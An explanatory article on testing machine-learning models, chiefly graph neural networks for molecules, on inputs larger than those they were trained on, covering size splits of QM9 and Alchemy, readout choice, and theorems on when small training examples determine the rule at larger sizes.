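# Testing machine-learning models on larger inputs than they were trained on

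## What a random split measures and what a size split measures

Every input to a machine-learning model has a size, called its system size. For a molecule, this is the number of atoms. For a graph, which is a set of nodes with links (edges) between some of them, it is the number of nodes. For a text, it is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes in. Researchers often train a model on small inputs and then use it on larger ones, because large training examples take too many resources to prepare or process. A model that stays accurate on the larger inputs has size generalisation, usually called length generalisation for sequences. The usual test, which splits the data at random, does not measure this ability, so researchers split the data by size instead.

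### How a benchmark score comes about

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a quantity to predict, a standard dataset with a training part and an evaluation part, a measure of error, and a public ranking of models by their scores. In practice, researchers usually split the data into three sets. They fit the model's parameters to the training set, then use the validation set to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They don't use the test set for any of these decisions, and they publish the model's error on it as the score.

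For numerical predictions that error is usually the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss. With *m* test examples, reference values *y* and predictions *f(x)*, it is

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| f(x_i) - y_i \right|$$

Overestimates and underestimates count alike, so they cannot cancel.

A score on a few thousand examples is useful mainly as an estimate of the expected error, which is the average error over all the examples the same source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for reading it that way: the test examples must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them.

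A random split, which assigns examples to the training and test sets by chance, largely meets these conditions. It also gives the two sets the same distribution, including the distribution of sizes. If a tenth of the molecules in a dataset have 20 atoms, a random test set of 13,000 will contain about 1,300 of them, give or take a few dozen, and about a tenth of the training molecules will also have 20 atoms. *Latent Diffusion-Based 3D Molecular Recovery from Vibrational Spectra* (2026) plots the atom counts for two collections of molecules and their random test sets, and the distributions are statistically similar. Test examples are in-distribution if they come from the same source and in the same mix as the training examples, and out-of-distribution if either differs.

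A short formula shows what this does to the score. Let *p(s)* be the share of the dataset with size *s*, and *R(s)* the model's expected error on inputs of that size. The quantity that a random split estimates is

$$R = \sum_{s} p(s)\,R(s)$$

If the dataset has no inputs of a given size, *p(s)* = 0 and the error at that size adds nothing to the sum, however large it is. A rare size has little weight. Two models can therefore score the same on a random split even if one of them is useless on inputs twice as large.

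### QM9 and the price of a label

Much of the work on molecules uses a dataset named QM9. In *Quantum chemistry structures and properties of 134 kilo molecules*, Ramakrishnan, Dral and colleagues (2014) built it from GDB-17, a database of 166 billion organic molecules. They took the 133,885 neutral molecules with up to nine atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or fluorine, not counting hydrogen. Chemists call atoms other than hydrogen heavy atoms, and usually measure a molecule's size by counting them. For each molecule, Ramakrishnan and colleagues computed a stable three-dimensional shape and properties including the dipole moment, the heat capacity, several energies of the whole molecule, and the energies of the highest occupied orbital (HOMO) and the lowest unoccupied orbital (LUMO), where orbitals are the states that electrons can occupy. A model's task is to predict such a property from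 the structure.

The number of possible molecules grows combinatorially with size, so the largest molecules make up most of the QM9 dataset. In *Where the Error Lives*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) drew a sample of 4,000 from a set of QM9 molecules. The median molecule had 18 atoms in total and nine heavy atoms, which is the maximum number of heavy atoms in the dataset. These molecules are small by current standards. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) describes more than 100 million calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, with an average of 50.

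Random splits are the norm for QM9. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, drew 10,000 molecules at random for validation and 10,000 for testing, and trained on the remaining 110,000 or so. *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) still refers to random shuffling as standard practice. The resulting sets share molecular formulas as well as molecule sizes. QM9 contains 6,095 molecules with the formula C₇H₁₀O₂, and a random 80/10/10 split into training, validation and test sets puts about 4,900 of them in the training set and about 610 in the test set. For this reason, *Disentangling Total-Variance and Signal-to-Noise-Ratio Improves Diffusion Models* (2025), which uses a random split, warns against taking its scores as evidence of performance on unseen compositions. Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Takamoto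 (2022), in *Do Better QM9 Models Extrapolate as Better Quantum Chemical Property Predictors?*, add that all three sets were prepared by the same procedure and so share whatever bias it introduced.

The labels in QM9 come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that works with the density of the electrons in space and avoids the far more complicated wavefunction of all the electrons together. In its standard form, due to Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, the calculation is a loop:

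1. Start from a guess at where the electrons are.
2. Build a matrix, the Hamiltonian, that describes how a single electron behaves in the field of the nuclei and the other electrons.
3. Diagonalise the matrix, which gives the orbitals and their energies.
4. Fill the lowest orbitals with the available electrons, which gives a new density, and return to step 2 until the density stops changing.

Sun and colleagues count about nine rounds for a typical molecule of this kind. The matrix has one row for each of the *n* basis functions, the building blocks of the orbitals, and *n* grows in proportion to the size of the molecule. Diagonalising the matrix takes on the order of *n*³ operations. (With B3LYP, the variant of DFT used to compute the QM9 labels, building the matrix formally takes *n*⁴.) As a rule of thumb, computing time grows with the cube of system size, so a molecule twice as large takes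 about eight times as long. Gilmer and colleagues give timings that fit this rule. On one processor core, a molecule with nine heavy atoms takes around an hour and one with 17 takes up to eight hours, while the rule gives a factor of 6.7.

These computing times add up over a whole dataset. *Alchemy* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) labelled 119,487 molecules with nine to 14 heavy atoms, using different software and including the search for each molecule's stable shape. This took 25 hours per molecule on average and about three million processor hours in total. Some forms of DFT need computing time that grows only in proportion to system size, and *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) applies one at the scale in its title. But their performance depends on the material, and *Learning the Kohn–Sham map with neural operators* (Khan, Hanisch and colleagues,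 2026) found no general method among the earlier ones that kept the accuracy of ordinary DFT across molecules, metals and insulators.

A trained network, by contrast, makes a prediction almost instantly. Gilmer and colleagues estimated that theirs was about 300,000 times as fast as the DFT calculation. A network saves the most time on large molecules, which also have the fewest labels. Researchers therefore want to train on small molecules and predict the properties of large ones.

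Large graphs can also be hard to label. If the task is to find the shortest round trip through all the nodes of a network, the training label is the true optimum. For many problems of this type, the worst-case running time of known exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the graph. A researcher can label a hundred thousand graphs of 20 nodes but perhaps none of 20,000 nodes.

For sequence tasks, the labels are often easy to compute even when the inputs are long. An ordinary program can add two 100-digit numbers as easily as two 5-digit ones. Training on long sequences, however, takes much more computation. Most current language models are transformers, networks that represent each token by a vector and update it in each layer with a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions. The network finds the weights by comparing tokens in pairs, a step known as attention. The number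 of pairs grows with the square of the length, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons. Longer texts also contain positions that never occur in the training data of a model trained on short ones.

### How a network handles inputs of different sizes

A model can face an unfamiliar size only if it accepts inputs of any size in the first place. For molecules and other graphs the usual choice is a graph neural network. It stores a vector for each node, which at the start records simple facts such as the chemical element, and then repeatedly updates that vector using the vectors of the node's neighbours. In the scheme that Gilmer and colleagues set out, node *i* with vector *z* first collects a message *q* from its neighbours *N(i)* and then combines the message with what it already holds:

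$$q_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \phi(z_i, z_j, a_{ij}), \qquad z_i^{\text{new}} = \psi(z_i, q_i)$$

Here *a* describes the edge, such as the type of bond or the distance between two atoms, and training determines the functions *φ* and *ψ*. After three rounds, a node's vector reflects everything within three steps of it. Because the same functions apply to every node, the network can run on a graph of nine nodes or nine thousand, though its output may not be accurate on the larger graph.

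To predict one number for a whole molecule, the network must combine all the node vectors into one. This step is called the readout, or pooling, and common choices are the sum, the mean and the maximum. The choice matters for size because some molecular properties grow with the system and others don't. Imagine two copies of a molecule, too far apart to affect each other. The total energy of the pair is twice that of one copy, and a quantity that grows in proportion to system size is called extensive. The energy of the highest occupied orbital is the same for the pair as for one copy, so it is intensive. Doubling the molecule doubles a sum over nodes but leaves a mean unchanged, so the conventional advice, as Zhang and colleagues report it, is to use the sum for extensive properties and the mean for intensive ones. A model with the wrong readout can still do well on a random split, since it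 only needs to be right for the sizes it has seen.

An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms, and the forces on them, from their elements and positions. The forces follow from how the energy changes as each atom moves, and chemists use them to simulate molecules in motion. Eberhard, Kainz and colleagues (2026) note in *Physics-Aligned Electronic Ground-State Learning Improves Generalization* that such potentials usually learn from DFT data and that their running time grows only linearly with system size. Because running time grows so slowly, accuracy is the only obstacle to applying a potential to a molecule far larger than any in its training set.

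In 2017, Gilmer and colleagues called for models that generalise to larger graphs, or at least for benchmarks that would expose failures to generalise. They gave two reasons to expect trouble with molecules. First, the distribution of distances between pairs of atoms depends heavily on the number of atoms. Second, every atom in their best models exchanged messages with every other, so the number of messages arriving at an atom also rose with the size of the molecule. A network trained only on sums of 20 messages may behave oddly when it sums 60.

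### Dividing the data by size

A size split puts the smaller examples in the training set and the larger ones in the test set. Sun and colleagues use both a random split and a size split on QH9, a dataset of DFT matrices for about 131,000 QM9 molecules. Their random split has 104,664 training and 13,084 test molecules. In their size split, the training set contains the 104,001 molecules with at most 20 atoms, including hydrogen. The validation set contains those with 21 or 22 atoms, and the test set contains the 9,335 with 23 or more.

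Sun and colleagues call the random split an interpolation test and say that the size split extrapolates in molecule size. In their usage, interpolation is prediction on inputs whose sizes the training set covered, and extrapolation is prediction on inputs larger than all, or nearly all, of those in the training set. (Researchers disagree about whether "interpolation" is the right word for inputs with very many dimensions.) "Nearly all" covers cases like Alchemy, where Chen and colleagues tested on molecules with 11 or 12 heavy atoms and trained mostly on those with nine or ten, but 5,840 of the 99,776 training molecules had more than ten. They chose this design because the compounds medicinal chemists work with have grown heavier over the years.

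In the formula, a size split replaces the weights *p(s)* with weights that fall on the large sizes. If the error is higher than on a random split, two things need settling before concluding that the model cannot handle larger inputs.

A model that fails on a size split may not also fail on the large molecules, graphs or texts that somebody wants to use it on. A size split of QM9 only tests molecules with up to nine heavy atoms, while a drug molecule may have thirty. Larger test molecules from another source may have labels computed with different software, in which case part of the measured error comes from the labels.

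A size split also doesn't show whether size itself causes a model's higher error on the test set, because other properties can change with size. In the QH9 size split, the median molecule has 17 atoms in training and 23 in the test set, but the median gap between the HOMO and LUMO energies also widens, from 6.43 to 8.10 electronvolts. Sun and colleagues report median matrix dimensions that, at 14 basis functions per heavy atom and five per hydrogen, fit a molecule with nine heavy atoms in both sets, with eight hydrogens in training and 14 in the test set. Chemists usually measure a molecule's size by its heavy atoms, and by that count such a molecule has not grown. Larger inputs can also be harder for any model, including one trained on them. If a model steadily overestimates by 0.001 electronvolts per atom, its total error is 0.017 electronvolts for the 17-atom molecule and 0.023 for the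 23-atom one, even though the error per atom is the same.

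## Proofs about when small examples settle the answer for large ones

A model can fail on larger inputs because several rules fit its training examples but disagree at larger sizes. In the simplest cases, a few lines of arithmetic show the disagreement. For richer models, some theorems prove that wrong rules still fit the small examples, and others give conditions under which only the right rule fits them.

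### Two readouts that fit the same molecules

Suppose every training molecule has nine atoms and the property to predict is extensive, with each atom contributing exactly 2 units. Every training label is then 18. For simplicity, assume the network gives all atoms in a molecule the same value. It can then fit the labels with a sum readout by giving each atom 2, or with a mean readout by giving each atom 18. Both versions have zero error on the training set and on a random test set, which also contains only nine-atom molecules. For a 12-atom molecule, the sum readout correctly predicts 24, but the mean readout still predicts 18.

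The sum readout has the opposite weakness. If the property is intensive and equals 5 for every molecule, a sum readout can fit the nine-atom molecules by assigning 5/9 to each atom, but it then predicts 6.67 for a 12-atom molecule.

| Property | Readout | Value per atom | Prediction at 9 atoms | Prediction at 12 atoms | Truth at 12 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive | Sum | 2 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
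| Extensive | Mean | 18 | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| Intensive | Sum | 5/9 | 5 | 6.67 | 5 |
| Intensive | Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A second training size decides between the two readouts. Ten-atom molecules have an extensive label of 20, and a mean readout that gives 18 at nine atoms also gives 18 at ten. But this only works because the choice was so narrow. Consider a model that can also learn a correction term:

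$$f(n) = 2n + c\,(n-9)(n-10)$$

This model is exact at nine and ten atoms for every value of *c*, but at 12 atoms it predicts 24 + 6*c*, which can be any number. A third training size would force *c* to zero, but a model with one more term could fit all three sizes and still be wrong at larger ones. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One such unit can add a term that is zero up to the largest training size and grows from there. No list of training sizes can rule out that term, so ruling it out requires a limit on the model or a penalty during training. Matching the readout to the property, as is usually advised, is one such limit.

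Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the model can express the true rule at every size, whether the data and the limits on the model together determine that rule, and whether training produces it. In the example, the mean readout cannot express the extensive rule. The model with the correction term can, but two training sizes don't determine *c*.

### Whether one network can express the rule at every size

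Many results on what graph networks can compute fix the number of nodes first. Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, separate this from the stronger requirement that size generalisation needs. Fixed-size approximation allows a different network for each number of nodes. Size-uniform approximation requires a single network *F*, with one set of parameters, that stays close to the target *T* on every graph *G*:

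$$\sup_{G} \left| F(G) - T(G) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

Ordinary graph networks give identical vectors to nodes with identical surroundings, so they cannot tell certain graphs apart. A popular remedy is to give each node a random number at the start, which breaks the ties and lets the networks approximate every function of the graph's structure at any fixed size. Nerem and colleagues prove that this universality does not extend across sizes for networks whose sensitivity to the starting numbers stays below the same bound at every size. In these networks, a finite set of colours can replace the random numbers with little loss. For some pairs of increasingly large graphs, the number of random colourings needed to tell them apart with a fixed set of colours grows exponentially with the size of the graphs.

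A network's depth also limits how far information can travel, so a network with five rounds of message passing cannot measure a path of 50 steps. Looped GNNs extend this reach by repeating a layer. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026) therefore treats the reach of information separately from the accuracy of each update.

### Local patterns that the small graphs lack

Even when a network can express the right rule, wrong rules may also fit the training data. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2021) proves that such wrong rules exist whenever the larger graphs all contain local structure that is absent from the smaller ones.

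Their central notion is the *d*-pattern of a node. A node's 0-pattern is its starting feature, such as its chemical element. Its *d*-pattern consists of its (*d*−1)-pattern and the number of neighbours with each (*d*−1)-pattern. If all nodes start with the same feature, the 1-pattern is the node's degree (its number of neighbours), and the 2-pattern adds the neighbours' degrees. In the table below, "2 (1, 2)" stands for a node of degree 2 whose neighbours have degrees 1 and 2.

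| Graph | 1-patterns | 2-patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 3 nodes | 1; 2 | 1 (2); 2 (1, 1) |
| Chain of 4 nodes | 1; 2 | 1 (2); 2 (1, 2) |
| Chain of 5 nodes | 1; 2 | 1 (2); 2 (1, 2); 2 (2, 2) |
| Chain of 6 or more nodes | 1; 2 | 1 (2); 2 (1, 2); 2 (2, 2) |
| Star: a centre and 3 others | 1; 3 | 1 (3); 3 (1, 1, 1) |
| Star: a centre and 4 others | 1; 4 | 1 (4); 4 (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Chains produce no new 2-patterns beyond five nodes. Every larger star has a centre of a new degree, and therefore a new 1-pattern.

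A network with *d* message-passing layers gives the same output to any two nodes with the same *d*-pattern. Conversely, for any finite list of *d*-patterns and any choice of outputs, some network with *d* + 2 layers produces exactly those outputs. Yehudai and colleagues derive their Theorem 5.1 from these facts. The theorem applies to any finite collection of small graphs and finite collection of large graphs where every large graph has at least one node whose *d*-pattern occurs in none of the small graphs. If a network of depth *d* can solve a task of predicting a number for each graph, then another network, of depth at most *d* + 3, is correct on all the small graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on every large graph.

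The proof builds the faulty network:

1. Start from the network that solves the task.
2. Add an entry to each node's final vector, equal to 0 if the node's pattern occurs in the small graphs and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Sum over the nodes. The extra entry comes to 0 for every small graph and to at least 1 for every large one.
4. Multiply that entry by a huge number and add it to the prediction.

Adding more small graphs doesn't help as long as the pattern stays absent. But the theorem only shows that such a network exists, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would produce the detector in step 2. Maehara and NT (2021), in *Learning on Random Balls is Sufficient for Estimating (Some) Graph Parameters*, also classify the theorem as a result about the existence of models, separate from what training on data obtains. The evidence on training comes from experiments by Yehudai and colleagues,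 who found larger errors where the patterns differed more.

The converse of the theorem does not hold either. In the opening example, the mean readout fails on the larger molecules even if they contain no new local pattern.

A companion theorem covers predictions for single nodes when the patterns overlap but differ in frequency. If some set of patterns accounts for 0.9% of the nodes in small graphs and 40% of those in large ones, then some network misclassifies nodes at those same rates. Yehudai and colleagues measured how far the frequencies differ between the smallest half and the largest tenth of several datasets, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.99 or more for three collections of social networks and 0.16 for two collections of chemical compounds. At 0.16, the error rate of a network constructed this way can be at most 16 percentage points higher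 on the large graphs than on the small ones. Predictions for whole molecules are less safe, since one unfamiliar atom can make them wrong.

The definition assumes that node features come from a finite set and that edges have no features. These assumptions suit a plain graph of atoms and bonds, but they suit the networks of Gilmer and colleagues less well because the edges there have distances as features, and two atoms rarely have exactly the same distances to their neighbours.

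### Counting edges

Yehudai and colleagues also work through a task for which they can write down every solution: counting the edges of a graph. Their network has one linear layer and a sum readout, and every node starts with the feature 1. A node contributes *w*₁ for itself, *w*₂ for each neighbour and a constant *b*. In a graph with *n* nodes and *m* edges, each edge makes two nodes neighbours, so the squared error is

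$$L = \left( n(w_1 + b) + 2m\,w_2 - m \right)^2$$

The correct rule has *w*₁ + *b* = 0 and *w*₂ = ½, and it works on every graph. If all training graphs have the same ratio of nodes to edges, however, any weights on the following line fit equally well:

$$w_2 = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{2m}\,(w_1 + b)$$

The complete graph on five nodes, in which every pair of nodes is linked, has ten edges. A network that adds 2 for each node and ignores neighbours gets this right, but on the complete graph with nine nodes it predicts 18 edges instead of 36. Adding the complete graph on six nodes, which has 15 edges, to the training examples leaves only the correct rule.

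Adding an example helps here if it has a different ratio of edges to nodes, which an example of a different size may not have. A ring has as many edges as nodes at every size, so a network trained on rings of a thousand different sizes can still be counting nodes. It will then report nine edges for the nine-node complete graph, which has 36. A ratio that barely changes is nearly as bad in practice. A chain of nine nodes has eight edges, so a network that counts 8/9 of an edge per node is exact on it. This network is off by only 0.11 on a chain of ten nodes, which is a small training error, but by 2.33 on a chain of 30.

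Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In this one-layer case, with small steps, it moves to the solution nearest its starting point. If the ratio is constant and the starting weights are random, the probability that it reaches the correct rule is zero. It does reach the correct rule if the ratios vary, because the loss then has no other minimum.

The standard penalty on large weights doesn't fix the constant-ratio case. Among all solutions for the five-node complete graph, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights has *w*₁ = *b* = 1/9 and *w*₂ = 4/9. On nine nodes it predicts 34 edges, which is closer to the correct count of 36 but still too low.

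### Covering every input with finitely many examples

For small examples to settle the answer at every size, a finite number of them must somehow stand in for infinitely many larger inputs. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, give conditions under which they can. The argument runs as follows, where an input is a graph, often with one node singled out:

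1. Choose a way to measure the distance between any two inputs, including inputs of different sizes.
2. Choose a radius *r* and find a finite set of inputs such that every possible input, however large, lies within *r* of a member. Such a set is an *r*-cover.
3. Require the true rule *f\** to change by at most *B\** times the distance between two inputs. A function with such a bound is Lipschitz.
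4. Train the model *f* on the cover, and add a penalty if its own bound *B*, computed from its weights, exceeds *B\**.
5. For a new input *x*, take the nearest training example *x*ᵢ and add up three gaps.

$$|f(x)-f^*(x)| \le \underbrace{|f(x)-f(x_i)|}_{\le\, B r} + \underbrace{|f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|}_{\text{training error}} + \underbrace{|f^*(x_i)-f^*(x)|}_{\le\, B^* r}$$

If both bounds are 2, the radius is 0.01, and the error on every training example is at most 0.005, then the error on an input of any size is at most 0.045. The training loss is an average, so it has to be small enough to rule out a large error on any single example.

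Step 2 removes size from the problem. If a node has neighbours of two kinds and the network takes the mean over them, the result depends only on the share of each kind. In a node with ten neighbours, the share of one kind can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and every possible share is within 0.05 of one of these 11 values. For this purpose, nodes with ten neighbours can therefore stand in for nodes with ten million. Wittig and colleagues prove that networks which combine neighbours by mean, maximum, minimum or a suitably normalised sum meet the requirements, under conditions on their weights and inputs.

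A plain sum can fail because it lets a network count neighbours, and the counts 1, 2, 3 and so on never get closer together. Wittig and colleagues prove that if the number of neighbours has no upper limit, no distance can both make this count Lipschitz and allow finite covers at every radius. Counting bonds in molecules avoids this problem because atoms form only a few bonds. Total energy is still a problem because it grows without limit as atoms are added, and a Lipschitz function on a finitely covered space must be bounded. Dividing by the number of atoms removes this obstacle, but the energy per atom must still satisfy the other conditions.

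The argument also needs a rule that the network can approximate with a fixed number of layers. One such rule is PageRank, which scores the nodes of a graph by repeatedly averaging their neighbours' scores. Each round multiplies the remaining error by a damping factor. With a factor of 0.85, 29 rounds bring the error below 0.01 on a graph of any size.

In its general form the theorem guarantees that a suitable training set exists without giving a practical way to find it. The set may also be enormous. Maehara and NT used a related covering argument for properties that one can estimate from a limited number of random looks at a graph, such as the density of triangles. (The number of nodes and the largest degree are not among them.) Their guarantee for an error of order *ε* asks for a number of examples that grows at least as fast as

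$$2^{2^{2^{1/\varepsilon}}}$$

up to constants and slowly varying factors in the top exponent. For *ε* = 1/3 this expression is about 10⁷⁷. They made no assumption about the kind of graph, and they note that such assumptions might improve the figure. *Learning to Approximate Uniform Facility Location via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reuses the covering argument for the problem of deciding where to open facilities, and again takes a cover as the training set. The training sets of the earlier section are different: QM9 lists small molecules systematically, but nobody chose it to lie close to all larger ones.

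### Shortest paths from a handful of small graphs

For one well-understood algorithm the training set can be tiny. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the length of the shortest path from a source node to every other node. The source starts with distance 0 and all other nodes with a very large number. At each step, node *v* looks at each neighbour *u*, adds the length *ℓ* of the connecting edge to the neighbour's current distance *x*, and keeps the smallest result:

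$$x_v^{\text{new}} = \min_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \left( x_u + \ell_{uv} \right), \qquad \ell_{vv}=0$$

After *K* steps of the Bellman-Ford algorithm, each node holds the length of the shortest path from the source with at most *K* edges. A graph network has the same form if each node combines its neighbours' values by taking a minimum. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, ask when training data guarantee that such a network carries out the algorithm.

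The proofs begin with a network that has five parameters and performs one step. Its ReLU units are either on or off, so on the training graphs it can compute only one of four linear formulas. Eight graphs, each a path of one or two edges, are enough to test them all. If the network's error at every node of these graphs is below *ε*/20, its output on any graph is within a factor of 1 ± *ε* of the correct value, plus or minus *ε*.

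A realistic network has thousands of parameters, and the spare ones could produce behaviour that appears only on larger graphs. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each parameter that is not zero. Consider a network with *L* message-passing layers whose internal functions each have *m* layers. The proof then has four parts:

1. The network can perform *K* steps of Bellman–Ford exactly with *mL* + *mK* + *K* non-zero parameters. For two steps, with *L* = *m* = 2, that is ten.
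2. The training set contains small graphs that no network with fewer non-zero parameters can fit well. The exact algorithm therefore attains the lowest possible penalised loss.
3. A network with so few non-zero parameters reduces to a chain of *K* simple updates, each with one factor for the node values and one for the edge lengths.
4. The remaining training graphs force those factors to agree with Bellman–Ford.

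If the penalised loss is within a small *ε* of its minimum, the relative error on every graph is at most *Mε*, where *M* is the number of nodes in the training set that the source can reach. This bound holds for graphs of any size, but only for *K* steps. Longer paths require running the network repeatedly.

The penalty discourages a model from including a detector for patterns absent from the training data, because the detector needs extra parameters. The data alone can't rule out such a detector, but the penalty isn't enough by itself either. In the edge-counting task with a constant ratio of edges to nodes, counting edges and counting nodes each take one non-zero weight, so the penalty doesn't favor either solution. The training graphs have to be chosen to distinguish between them.

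Wittig and colleagues reduce the training set to *K* + 1 path graphs and replace the count of non-zero parameters with a weighted sum of their absolute values, which gradient descent can handle directly. But the network must have exactly *K* layers, and the edge lengths in the training graphs and the strength of the penalty grow exponentially with *K*. They also show that no standard message-passing network can approximate the distances unless the source node is marked.

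### When a larger input is a finer sample of the same thing

Another body of theory doesn't require special training graphs, but assumes more about how small and large inputs relate. In *On Transferring Transferability*, Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025) first decide which inputs of different sizes should count as equivalent. One option is to add zeros, so that the list (2, 4) is equivalent to (2, 4, 0). Another is to duplicate every element, so that (2, 4) is equivalent to (2, 4, 2, 4). Adding a zero leaves the sum at 6, but duplication doubles it. Duplication leaves the mean at 3, but adding a zero lowers it to 2. Duplication also leaves the maximum unchanged, while adding a zero changes it if all the numbers are negative.

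Levin and colleagues call a model compatible if it gives equal answers to equivalent inputs. They call it transferable if it is also continuous, meaning that inputs close to each other get close outputs, whatever their sizes. If inputs of growing size approach a limit, and an input of size *n* is within *R(n)* of that limit, then a suitably smooth transferable model's outputs at sizes *n* and *m* differ by at most a constant times *R(n)* + *R(m)*. For lists of independent random draws from one distribution, a network with a mean readout approaches its limit at a rate of 1/√*n*, so a hundredfold increase in size cuts the remaining difference tenfold.

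They use this to bound the gap between a model's training error at size *n* and its expected error on the limiting objects. The bound shrinks with more training examples and with larger ones, and it grows with the variety of the data. The true rule must respect the same equivalence as the model. In the opening example, an extensive property matches the sum because it doesn't change when "nothing" is added to a molecule, while an intensive property matches the mean because it doesn't change when the molecule is duplicated.

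For graphs, the usual limiting object is a graphon, a function *W(x, y)* with values between 0 and 1. Drawing a graph from it means giving each node a random number between 0 and 1, then linking each pair with the probability that *W* assigns to their numbers. Graphs of different sizes drawn from one graphon are samples of the same object at different resolutions. *From Small to Large* (Alokhina and Li, 2025) proves a similar bound for transformers on graphs and sets of points drawn from a continuous source.

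A fixed graphon is a poor model of molecules. In graphs drawn from one, the average number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of nodes, whereas a carbon atom has at most four bonds however large the molecule. A longer molecule is also a different object from a shorter one, not a finer sample of the same object. Nerem and colleagues, in their work on shortest paths, call such models of the data restrictive. A result by Maehara and NT comes somewhat closer to molecules. It covers random graphs in which every node has the same fixed number of neighbours. Beyond a certain size, these graphs look alike when sampled through small neighbourhoods.

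### How many examples it takes

Transferability concerns a given model and leaves open how much data is needed to learn a good one. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) study that question in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*. They treat a rule as a weighted sum of features that have the same meaning at every size, such as the average of some node value or the frequency of a small subgraph. They assume that the true rule has exactly the same weights at all sizes. In the opening example, this corresponds to having already picked the right readout. The learner then only has to estimate the weights from *N* examples of one size.

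The difficulty is that the number of features up to complexity *k* grows roughly as *e* to the power *k* log *k* for graphs of unrestricted size, but only as a power of *k* for any one fixed size. If the part of the rule beyond complexity *k* shrinks as a power of *k*, the squared error at the training size falls as a power of *N*, but the squared error guaranteed for all larger sizes at once falls only as a power of log *N*. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that no other architecture or training method can do better across the whole class of such rules. If the contribution of complex features instead shrinks exponentially and fast enough, the error across sizes also falls as a power of *N*.

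These rates describe what happens as *N* grows without limit, and the powers at a fixed size can be very small. For sets of nine elements with one number each, and a rule whose remainder shrinks as 1/*k*, the formulas give *N* to the power −1/10 at the training size and (log *N*)⁻² across sizes. Ignoring constants, the first becomes smaller than the second only at around 10³⁹ examples. The result also concerns the hardest rules in the class, and a particular rule may be much easier. *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling* (2026) addresses the related question of when the error on inputs up to some size limits the error at every size.

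### Whether training arrives at the rule

Most of the positive theorems above assume a network that already fits suitable examples well. Wittig and colleagues say they do not guarantee that gradient-based training will reach such a network. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds statistical guarantees for trained graph networks only in the special case of linear graph convolutional networks, which leave out the non-linear steps between layers.

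A few exact results exist for very simple networks, and they are not encouraging. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (2023) analyses a one-layer network with a sum readout that learns to sort graphs into two classes. The correct class depends only on the node features, so the network should ignore the edges. In the training graphs, every node has exactly *r* neighbours. If a linear rule can separate the classes and the network fits them perfectly, gradient descent converges to weights that are *r* times as large for the neighbours' features as for the node's own. With *r* = 3, the features of a node with three neighbours count 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 times, and those of a node with four neighbours count 13 times. This does no harm on the training graphs, where all nodes count equally, but on graphs with mixed degrees the network wrongly gives extra weight to nodes with more neighbours.

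For shortest paths, the theorem of Nerem and colleagues avoids the problem because the lowest possible penalised loss is known in advance. Anyone can compute a trained network's loss and check whether it is close enough to that minimum for the guarantee to apply. A two-step network that they trained with a related penalty passed this check. The check requires a network whose structure matches a known algorithm and training graphs chosen to single out that algorithm, and a graph network trained on QM9 meets neither requirement.

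## Dividing one molecular dataset by size

Researchers have to measure how networks trained on ordinary molecular data perform at larger sizes, because no theorem establishes it. The easiest way is to take an existing dataset and change only how they divide it into training and test sets. They train the same network once on each division and compare the two test errors. All the labels come from one DFT procedure, so a change of software or settings cannot explain a difference. Researchers have tested many networks on both kinds of division for two datasets, Alchemy and QH9. The error rises by a third to a half or more on the larger molecules in Alchemy, but the standard error measure falls in QH9.

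### Alchemy

Chen and colleagues divided Alchemy in two ways. For the baseline, they sorted the molecules by the gap between the HOMO and LUMO energies and divided them into consecutive groups of ten. They randomly assigned eight molecules from each group to the training set, one to the validation set and one to the test set. This keeps the spread of gaps equal in all three sets. Size played no part in the assignment, so the baseline serves the same purpose as a random split. For the size split, they held out 3,951 validation and 15,760 test molecules, all with 11 or 12 heavy atoms. The remaining training set is slightly larger than the baseline's 95,591 molecules, so a shortage of examples cannot explain a higher error on the size split.

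Each network predicted 12 properties at once. Chen and colleagues rescaled every property to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which let them average errors across properties with different units. An error of 0.05 is then 5% of a standard deviation.

| Network | Information about edges | Baseline error | Size-split error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN with distances | Bond type and distance | 0.0451 | 0.0655 | 45% |
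| MPNN | Bond type | 0.1355 | 0.1808 | 33% |
| RGCN | Bond type | 0.1403 | 0.1843 | 31% |
| GIN | Bond or no bond | 0.1417 | 0.2157 | 52% |
| GGNN | Bond type | 0.1421 | 0.1862 | 31% |
| LanczosNet | Bond type | 0.1557 | 0.2233 | 43% |
| GAT | Bond or no bond | 0.1566 | 0.2304 | 47% |
| GCN | Bond or no bond | 0.1602 | 0.2542 | 59% |
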